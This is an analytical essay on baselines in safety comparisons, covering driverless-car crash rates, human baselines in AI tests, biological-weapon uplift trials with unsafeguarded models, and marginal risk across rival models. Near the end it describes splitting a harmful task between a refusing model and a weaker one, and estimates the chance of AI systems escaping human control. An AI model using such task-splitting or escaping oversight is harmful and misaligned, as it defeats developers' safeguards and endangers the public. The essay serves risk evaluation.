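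Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

The researchers' judgments fit other evidence reasonably well. The federal data listed police involvement for 68% of the crashes the researchers considered reportable and 16% of those they did not. But such judgments are sensitive to wording. When Jang had a language model apply a similar test, adding or removing irrelevant details changed its answer about 18% of the time.

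The two sets of human injury rates differ most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries accounts for almost the whole gap. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is still 3.6 times as high after accounting for that correction. Geography probably explains much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, and often had to match crashes to it by place name because the records lacked coordinates. Waymo's figure reflects the streets where its taxis drive most.

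These differences let us recompute Waymo's main result. Every row below uses the same count of about 182 injury crashes for Waymo's cars.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Crashes expected | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 3.77 | 1,023 | 82% |
| No weighting by neighbourhood | 2.92 | 793 | 77% |
| No correction for unreported injuries | 2.56 | 696 | 74% |
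| IIHS rate for San Francisco, corrected for unreported injuries | 2.30 | 625 | 71% |

The second row assumes that weighting still raises the human rate by 29%, as it did in 2024. The third probably understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's own count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. The choice of benchmark changes the number of injury crashes avoided from about 840 to about 440, a large difference for anyone calculating benefits in money. It does not change the conclusion that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers.

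The age of the human-driven cars used for comparison makes little difference. Waymo reports that, in a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

### Empty taxis and extra traffic

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang compared the share of police-reportable or similarly serious crashes that injured someone. It was 66% for human drivers and 28% for driverless vehicles, but 44% for driverless vehicles with people in them. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap between human drivers and driverless vehicles.

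Whether to adjust for the driverless cars' empty trips depends on the purpose of the comparison. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a human driver wants to know the risk with someone in the car. A city counting injuries should include the empty trips, because an empty car puts fewer people at risk. Waymo adds that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that empty seats explain only part of the reduction in injuries.

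The city also has to count extra traffic, because the effect on injury crashes depends on how many human-driven miles the taxis replace. By Waymo's figures, a mile in its cars carries 18% of the injury crashes of a human-driven mile. If 100 taxi miles replace 50 human-driven miles, injury crashes fall. If they replace only 10, because most passengers would have taken a train, injury crashes rise even though the cars are much safer than human drivers. Waymo is therefore using the wrong threshold when it argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

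### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla has published safety figures since 2018 for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot, one per 963,000 miles in Teslas without it, and one per 702,000 miles for all American drivers. Compared with the figure for all American drivers, Autopilot appears to make driving nearly ten times as safe.

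Critics object that drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose the software has no effect, and drivers crash once per 5 million miles on freeways and once per million on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of other miles are on freeways, the crash rate with Autopilot will still be 63% lower than the rate without it.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, by Noah Goodall, adjusts the crash rates in Tesla's early reports for road type and driver age. Before these adjustments, Autopilot appeared to lower the crash rate by 43% compared with Teslas that had only safety features such as automatic braking. Adjusting for freeway driving cut the reduction to 10%. Adjusting for the age differences between Tesla owners and the general public raised Tesla's crash rates by 11%. Goodall couldn't compare Teslas directly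 with all American cars because the reports did not make clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

In January 2023, Tesla also revised its old figures. It merged two categories of driving without Autopilot, removed duplicates and dropped crashes too minor to set off an airbag or other restraint. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that the revised figures gave surprisingly heavy weight to cars with their safety features turned off, although most drivers leave them on. That would make driving without Autopilot look more dangerous.

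In November 2025, Tesla began publishing separate figures for its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It reported about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with 699,000 for American drivers. Here too, a person is watching the road and can take over, so the figure measures the driver and software together, not the software alone. Supervision also brings its own risks. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony makes drivers less attentive and that many trust the technology too much.

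Professional drivers would be a closer match for a taxi service than car owners. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The estimated human crash rate was one per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. This is 27 times the police-reported rate that Teoh and colleagues found in the city, mainly because it includes minor bumps. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that some of the assumptions behind the estimate make ride-hail drivers look worse than they are.

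### Attentive drivers and careful drivers

Average crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted or aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that these rates reflect how people drive rather than how well a human could drive. Careful drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average to equal Waymo's injury rate. Nobody knows whether they achieve this, because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention.

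Waymo's researchers have therefore built a model of a driver who always pays attention. They call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and use it in simulations:

1. The researchers choose a dangerous situation that another road user causes, such as a car pulling out.
2. The simulated driver takes a certain time to respond, then brakes or steers away.
3. Waymo's software faces the same situation.
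4. The researchers compare how many collisions each has and how many of these would injure someone.

The response time assumed for the human driver largely determines how strict the test is. If a car is travelling at 30 mph when an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, a driver who brakes firmly after 0.8 seconds stops just in time, while one who does so after 1.2 seconds hits the obstacle at about 17 mph. Software that hits it at 10 mph does better than the slower driver but worse than the faster one. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing the response time is similar to choosing a different percentile of the human population.

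Waymo's advantage is smaller against this stricter baseline. In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the company's researchers found that the modeled attentive driver would have avoided 62.5% of collisions and Waymo's software 75%. The software had a third fewer collisions than the modeled driver. The study covers less than the crash rates do because it only tests responses to danger that somebody else created, so a car that often created danger itself could still do well.

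The United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping systems also includes a numerical model of a competent driver. In this model, which comes from Japan, the driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that NIEON brakes similarly but can also steer to avoid a crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The quoted phrase resembles the test for careless driving in existing British law, but the Act gives no crash rate or response time for such a driver.

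An automated vehicle can make the roads safer without being as safe as a careful driver. Suppose average drivers have four crashes per million miles, careful drivers have two, and the automated vehicle has three. Replacing average drivers with it would reduce crashes, even though a careful driver would have fewer. A vehicle with only one crash per million miles would be safer than the careful driver, but it could still make the roads more dangerous if most of its trips added traffic instead of replacing human-driven trips.

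### Human baselines in AI tests

Tests of language models raise the same questions about whom to compare the models with. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 39%, which was better than the non-experts but much worse than the experts.

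The time limit can also change whether humans or AI agents score higher. In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research problems in a test called RE-Bench. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. Today's agents are far more capable, but a human baseline still needs a stated time limit.

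Many published baselines leave out such details. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 studies that compared AI models with people. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable claims about which performed better. Their main recommendations are to:

- define the population that the human participants represent, then recruit enough people from it;
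- give people and models the same questions, or at least a representative sample of them;
- make instructions, tools and effort comparable, and check the quality of people's answers;
- report the statistical uncertainty in both scores;
- publish enough about the participants, their pay and their training for others to judge the result.

Sample size matters because experts differ. Suppose five experts score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 on a test, and a model scores 78. Beating their average of 75 does not establish that the model has passed expert level, because the 95% confidence interval for the average expert runs from about 61 to 89, and two of the five beat the model. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not settle whether the model should have to beat the average expert or the best one. For a task that hospitals give to specialists, the average may be too low a standard.

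Giving people and models the same instructions doesn't always make a comparison fair. A person may need a break or a clear screen layout, while a model may need a different prompt to show what it can do. Wei and colleagues' advice is most useful when it leads evaluators to explain such differences, since removing all of them would often mean testing people in conditions nobody works in.

### Comparing without known right answers

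All these tests assume that someone knows the correct answer, but nobody can say what score a grant application truly deserved. Chen and colleagues consider an organisation where two reviewers score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than a point. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model.

Chen and colleagues accept the existing pair of reviewers as tolerably safe and look for differences. Evaluators can give the model the same application several times, reword it without changing its meaning, and see whether the score changes. They can also measure how much more or less often the model disagrees with a human reviewer than two humans disagree with each other. Experts then need to examine only the most important disagreements. Chen and colleagues also propose contests, such as debates in which each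 system tries to persuade the other, but winning a debate seems a weak sign of being able to judge a grant application.

Consistency and agreement can both mislead. A model that gave every application a 3 would be perfectly consistent but useless. A model trained on the reviewers' past scores might agree with them because it had learned their prejudices, and Chen and colleagues warn that such agreement may mean little. The method can show that a new process behaves differently from the old one, but it assumes without testing that the old one was good.

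### When using AI changes the human benchmark

People may perform differently without AI once they are used to working with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it.

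The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less attentive or motivated when they work without it.

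The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that the records didn't show. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures, and the study did not test whether the doctors recovered it. The result is a good reason to measure the effect again in a randomised trial.

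Whether the AI appears to help or harm depends on the baseline. Doctors using it found adenomas 2.9 percentage points more often than unaided doctors in the same months, but 3.1 points less often than unaided doctors did before the AI was introduced. Chance alone could explain either gap. If both are real, a hospital that compares the AI only with its present unaided staff would credit it with making up part of a decline that the AI had caused.

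As with the nurses' advice line, the current unaided rate is useful for deciding whether to switch the AI off, and the earlier rate is useful for judging whether the hospital should have adopted it. The second comparison is possible only if someone measured unaided performance before the hospital adopted the AI.

### Developers who won't work without AI

In software development, researchers are having trouble finding people for the human baseline. In its first productivity trial, published in July 2025, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

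METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new recruits. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought the true savings were probably larger.

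The main reason was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

If developers hold back the tasks where AI saves the most time, a trial will underestimate the overall saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to three hours each and the other five to nine, an overall saving of 40%. If she submits only the second five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen which tasks to submit.

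Even the hours became hard to count, because some developers started several AI agents at once and did other work while the agents ran. The time between starting and finishing a task therefore no longer measured the effort it took.

METR is considering shorter trials, higher pay and tasks chosen by the researchers. Assigning tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but the assigned tasks may not resemble their real work. It also wouldn't stop some developers from refusing to work without AI. Those still willing to do so may be the ones who gain least from AI, and a trial that recruits only them will underestimate how much it helps everyone else.

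## Measuring what a model adds for someone who would misuse it

When AI companies test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, they also need people who will work without AI. They want the answer before any attack happens, so they can't count injuries as Waymo does. Instead they measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the tools given to the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that the model helps, and the evidence doesn't always show an improvement.

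### How an uplift trial works

A trial of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in the model's system card (the document on a model's abilities and risks that accompanies its release) in May 2025, followed these steps:

1. The company recruited outside participants in groups of eight to ten.
2. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups had the same resources plus a Claude model with its safeguards removed.
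3. Everyone had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The task was entirely written.
4. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps.
5. Anthropic compared the scores with limits based on its analysis of the threat. It considered the risk acceptable if the model multiplied the control group's score by 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it multiplied the score by 5 or more.

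The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It decided that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

The participants should resemble the people whose misuse the company fears. For known types of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) focuses on people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A trial with experienced virologists could miss help that only beginners need.

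The scoring matters just as much. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical error. If Anthropic had counted only plans without such errors, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

### Why the control group decides the result

Suppose that 60% of people complete a task with a new model. The measured uplift depends on what everyone else may use.

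| Control group's tools | Success without the new model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 |
| Internet and an older model | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

A company that treats a doubling as dangerous would restrict the model after the first trial and release it after the second, even though the model performed identically in both. The first trial's control group matches a pre-AI baseline, while the second trial's matches a post-AI baseline.

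The difference in success rates is a better measure than the ratio for estimating how much harm might follow. An increase from 20% to 60% and one from 0.1% to 0.3% are both threefold, but among 1,000 people who try, the first adds 400 successes and the second adds two. The ratio is useful when the trial task is much easier than the real one, because analysts can apply it to the real task's lower starting rate, but they have to assume that the model would multiply success by the same amount on the harder task. Neither figure shows whether a model would lead more people to try.

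The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. In the Opus 4 trial, even a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's 25%, so no model could have reached the danger level of five. Anthropic's alternative danger level was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the scores, no model could have reached it either, since the largest possible difference was 0.75.

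Opus 4 would have exceeded the lower limit of 2.8 with the same score of 63% if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%.

### Small groups and unsuitable tasks

With ten people per group, testers often can't distinguish a large effect from chance. If six of ten people succeed with a model and two of ten succeed without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 20%, testers need about 23 people per group. If an older model raises the control group's rate to 40%, they need about 97 per group.

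The Opus 4 figures are similarly uncertain. Anthropic gave both the 25% and the 63% a range of plus or minus 13 points. If that range describes the spread among about nine people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift is roughly 1.7 to 3.7 times, and the limit of 2.8 falls well inside it.

Detecting rare successes requires still larger groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests giving the model to at least 100 people as a starting point for detecting successes that happen 1% of the time. With 100 people, there is still a 37% chance that nobody succeeds. Testers would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

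A task that is too easy or too hard can also hide an effect. If 95% of the control group succeeds, a model can add at most five percentage points. If everyone fails, the results will show no uplift even if the model helped people get much further. Testers can reduce this problem by running a pilot first and recording how many steps each person completes.

### The trial with 153 novices

Written plans also leave out the manual skill and equipment that laboratory work requires. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that studies of people doing the physical work are probably needed to answer sceptics of AI-driven biological risk.

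*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that resembled the stages of making a virus but used harmless materials. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

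The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Five people in the internet group did so (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%).

| Outcome | Model group's success rate divided by internet group's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
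| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, the value that indicates no effect. Growing cells came closest to a clear result: 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

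The core sequence turned out to be too hard to tell the researchers much. They had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also tested only for improvement, so they could not have established that the models made people perform worse.

The models' limited benefit may be partly due to how people used them. Eliciting a model's full ability is difficult for beginners, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

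### What the null result can show now

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at laboratory work within eight weeks. The confidence interval for the core outcome excludes a gain of more than seven percentage points, far below the 22 points the researchers had planned to detect. But the interval is still consistent with a doubling of the low success rate, which could matter greatly if many people tried.

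Hong and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence about the models available in December 2026, because models have improved since the study and people have had more practice with them. The researchers warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. They also supplied the equipment and materials and tested the stages separately, so even a success would not have shown that someone could complete a whole project alone.

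*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another trial from the same period, in which 57 novices answered written biology questions 4.16 times as accurately with models of about the same generation as without them. The laboratory estimate was 1.4, which suggests that written tests can greatly overstate practical help, although the studies used different tasks and measures.

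The internet group's results will remain useful for planning new trials, but a researcher who tested a 2026 model on the same tasks would need a new control group, because a difference from the 2025 success rate could come from better recruits, higher pay or clearer instructions.

### Trials in system cards

Few developers publish such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In an earlier trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, OpenAI found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant.

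Anthropic's system cards from 2026 describe several kinds of comparison.

| Model and exercise | People using the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April), virus protocol | 12 | 6 with internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April), catastrophic scenario | 10 | No control group | No plan that graders judged both greatly helped by the model and likely to work |
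| Claude Mythos 5 (June), chemical scenario | 7 | 3 with internet only | Moderate uplift |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June), crop protection | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | Graders' estimates of the time needed without AI | 16 hours, against 40–95 working days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September), crop protection | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | Participants' opinions | 7 of 9 called the task impossible without the model |

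In the virus-protocol trial, Anthropic found that biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. But the internet-only control group had six people, so one person making six more critical errors would raise its average by one error.

Comparisons across trials are even less reliable. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. Everyone had 16 hours of working time, but the earlier group could spread it over four days instead of three.

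The virus-protocol trial also used a different kind of danger threshold from the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18, regardless of the control group's results. With a fixed threshold, a badly chosen control group can't affect the conclusion. But meeting the threshold doesn't show that the model was responsible, because skilled biologists might meet it without the model.

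By September, the comparison relied largely on experts' judgment. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond "textbooks/simple web search". Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Such ratings can help identify a model's particular strengths and mistakes, but the average of three ratings that differ this much isn't reliable.

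Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable when a company already applies the safeguards that a bad result would require. It is less reassuring when the company says its model has not reached a higher danger level.

### When web search returns AI answers

A control group limited to the internet now has access to AI too, because search engines put AI-written answers above or in place of their links. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that this makes the comparison less clean. Participants can also use a chatbot at home after the day's session.

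Such leaks usually make a model look safer. In the earlier example, 20% succeed without AI and 60% with the model. If AI answers help a quarter of the control group as much as the model would, that group's success rate rises to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. The measured uplift falls from 40 percentage points to 30, or from threefold to twofold as a ratio.

Whether this is an error depends on the comparison the testers intended. In an earlier explanation of its trials, Anthropic chose the internet as the "most easily accessible alternative" to a model. For many people, that alternative now includes an AI answer. But the Mythos Preview card defines uplift relative to the tools of 2023, and Anthropic's current policy uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. Under that definition, testers should remove today's AI answers and arguably also give the control group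 a 2023 model such as GPT-4.

Blocking AI is practical in a supervised trial. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on both the devices and the network, and banned study at home. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but it would have taken much more AI use than was reported to hide a substantial effect.

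Researchers can also hide AI answers on people's own computers. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Ananya Sen and Saharsh Agarwal describe a browser extension that did this for a randomly chosen group in an experiment with about a thousand people. But enforcing a search mode at home can be difficult. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks* reports that many more people dropped out of another group, whose searches the extension redirected to Google's AI Mode, and that users could bypass the redirection by changing the search address. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the groups are no longer comparable. Hiding AI answers also leaves AI-written web pages in the results.

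A web archive from 2023 would exclude most of those pages. It would be harder to search, because it wouldn't include the search engine that once ranked its pages. It would also exclude three years of research papers and instructional videos by people. If only the control group used the archive, the model's measured benefit would include the benefit of that material. Giving both groups the archive would solve this problem, provided the model couldn't search the current web.

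Experts' estimates avoid the need for a control group, but forecasts for the novice trial show how inaccurate they can be. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. If 20% of people succeeded with a later model, the uplift would be 1.7 times using the forecast of 12% as the baseline, but 3 times using the measured 6.6%.

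The estimate for the crop-protection exercise could be wrong by a similar factor and still show a large time saving. Anthropic reports that graders estimated, on average, that the work would take 72.5 working days without AI. At eight hours a day, that is 36 times as long as the 16 hours the teams needed, or 18 times if the graders meant one person's time, since each team had two people. Even if the estimate were halved, the work would take at least nine times as long without AI.

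The participants' belief that the task was impossible without the model is weaker evidence. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. Testers could check both kinds of estimate by having a few teams attempt the task without AI and asking the graders to predict those teams' results before seeing them.

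## Comparing a new model with earlier or rival models

A new AI model can look half as dangerous when the control group has an older model as when it has only the internet. Developers often have good reason to compare the new model with an older one, since it usually resembles something people can already use. The result depends on which earlier or rival model evaluators choose as the reference model for this comparison, and how often they replace it.

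### The case for marginal risk

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. A developer can't recall an open model or stop people from removing its safeguards, so some critics wanted governments to restrict such models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied that researchers should measure the danger against what people could already do with closed models or tools such as web search. For example, a test showing that a model can explain how to grow a bacterium is weak evidence of added danger if a library book explains it equally well.

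Kapoor and colleagues proposed that an analyst name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence of added risk. The analyst should also ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state every assumption. When they checked published studies of misuse against this list, they found that the research was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models, so it was unclear whether the risk was low or nobody had measured it properly.

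Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, and it shows what a restriction would achieve. Suppose that 100 people a year ask a new model for help with a certain crime. If all 100 would get the same help elsewhere after a refusal, restricting the model prevents no crimes and inconveniences its honest users. If 40 would give up, the restriction stops 40 attempts. Williams and colleagues point to similar reasoning in biological research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus adds less risk than a laboratory working with a new virus, though those laboratories have strict regulators.

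The comparison can also go out of date. A company that runs its model on its own servers can repair or withdraw it overnight, and a rival that relaxed its safeguards because of that model would then lose its justification for doing so. An open model, by contrast, will remain available once it is on thousands of computers.

### How a moving baseline hides a growing risk

Unlike a pre-AI baseline, which stays fixed, a post-AI baseline moves every time someone releases a more dangerous model. Baseline drift is the gradual worsening of the baseline as evaluators reset it to current conditions. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that with a moving baseline, each model can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

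Suppose that a certain kind of attack had a 1% chance of happening each year with the technology of 2023, and that each new model may raise the current chance by 5%. After n releases, the yearly chance is

1% × 1.05ⁿ

| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase since the previous release | Increase since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.05% | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 1.22% | 5% | 22% |
| 10th | 1.63% | 5% | 63% |
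| 20th | 2.65% | 5% | 165% |

Ten releases that each obey the rule can together add 63%. Five companies that each release two models a year would reach that total in twelve months. A rule that capped the increase at 20% over the 2023 level would have stopped the fourth release.

Small increases from one model to the next are also harder to detect. If 20% of people complete a dangerous task with the old model and 21% with the new one, testers need about 25,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After ten such increases, each 5% in relative terms, the success rate is 32.6%, and testers need only about 190 people per group to distinguish it from the original 20%. A company that tests each model only against the last one could run ten honest trials, find no significant effect in any of them, and miss an increase that one trial against the original baseline would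 probably have found.

A fixed baseline misleads in a different way, because it attributes every developer's contribution to the latest one. The tenth model added only 0.08 of the total increase of 0.63 percentage points in the table. A company deciding whether to release that model needs the 0.08 figure, while a government deciding whether the public is safe needs the 0.63 figure or, better still, the absolute risk of 1.63%.

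*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because no single developer controls the total.

### What a developer must verify about a rival

Drift can happen when a company compares a new model with its own earlier ones. Comparing it with a rival's adds another problem, because the company knows less about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit, examined this practice in October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by then, and at least six of the frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Judging risk this way could let a company weaken its safeguards after a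 rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

To justify doing so, the company has to establish three things:

1. The rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. This is difficult to determine even for one's own model, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare.
2. The rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider can't always detect them from the model's behaviour. Two companies can also get equal protection from different techniques.
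3. Weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company needs to decide how large an increase is meaningful, and which safeguards it can relax without exceeding it.

Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would carry out these checks. If a company has an 80% chance of being right on each of the three points, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right on all three. Competition may also bias the errors, since a company that wants to relax its safeguards has a reason to underrate its rival's.

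Whether a new model changes the total risk when a rival's model is already available depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Criminals may know only the most famous models. They may also lack the skill or computing power to run an open model but find a commercial chatbot easy to use.

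The assumption least likely to hold is that two models together are no more useful than one. In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed how someone could combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that does not. The weaker model splits the task into parts, and the capable one solves the difficult parts that look innocent.

For accidents, a rival's poor safeguards are hardly relevant. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and injures 5 per million each year through bad medical advice. A larger company's chatbot has 90 million users and better safeguards, so it injures 1 per million each year.

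| Larger company's safeguards | Injuries among rival's users | Injuries among its own users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Lowered to the rival's level | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The larger company could truthfully claim that its chatbot was no more dangerous than one already on the market. There would still be 360 more injuries, because its own users were not using the rival's chatbot.

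The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of systems. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two independent models have a 2% chance that at least one escapes, and ten have almost 10%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which could make the risk rise faster.

### Two ways for standards to fall

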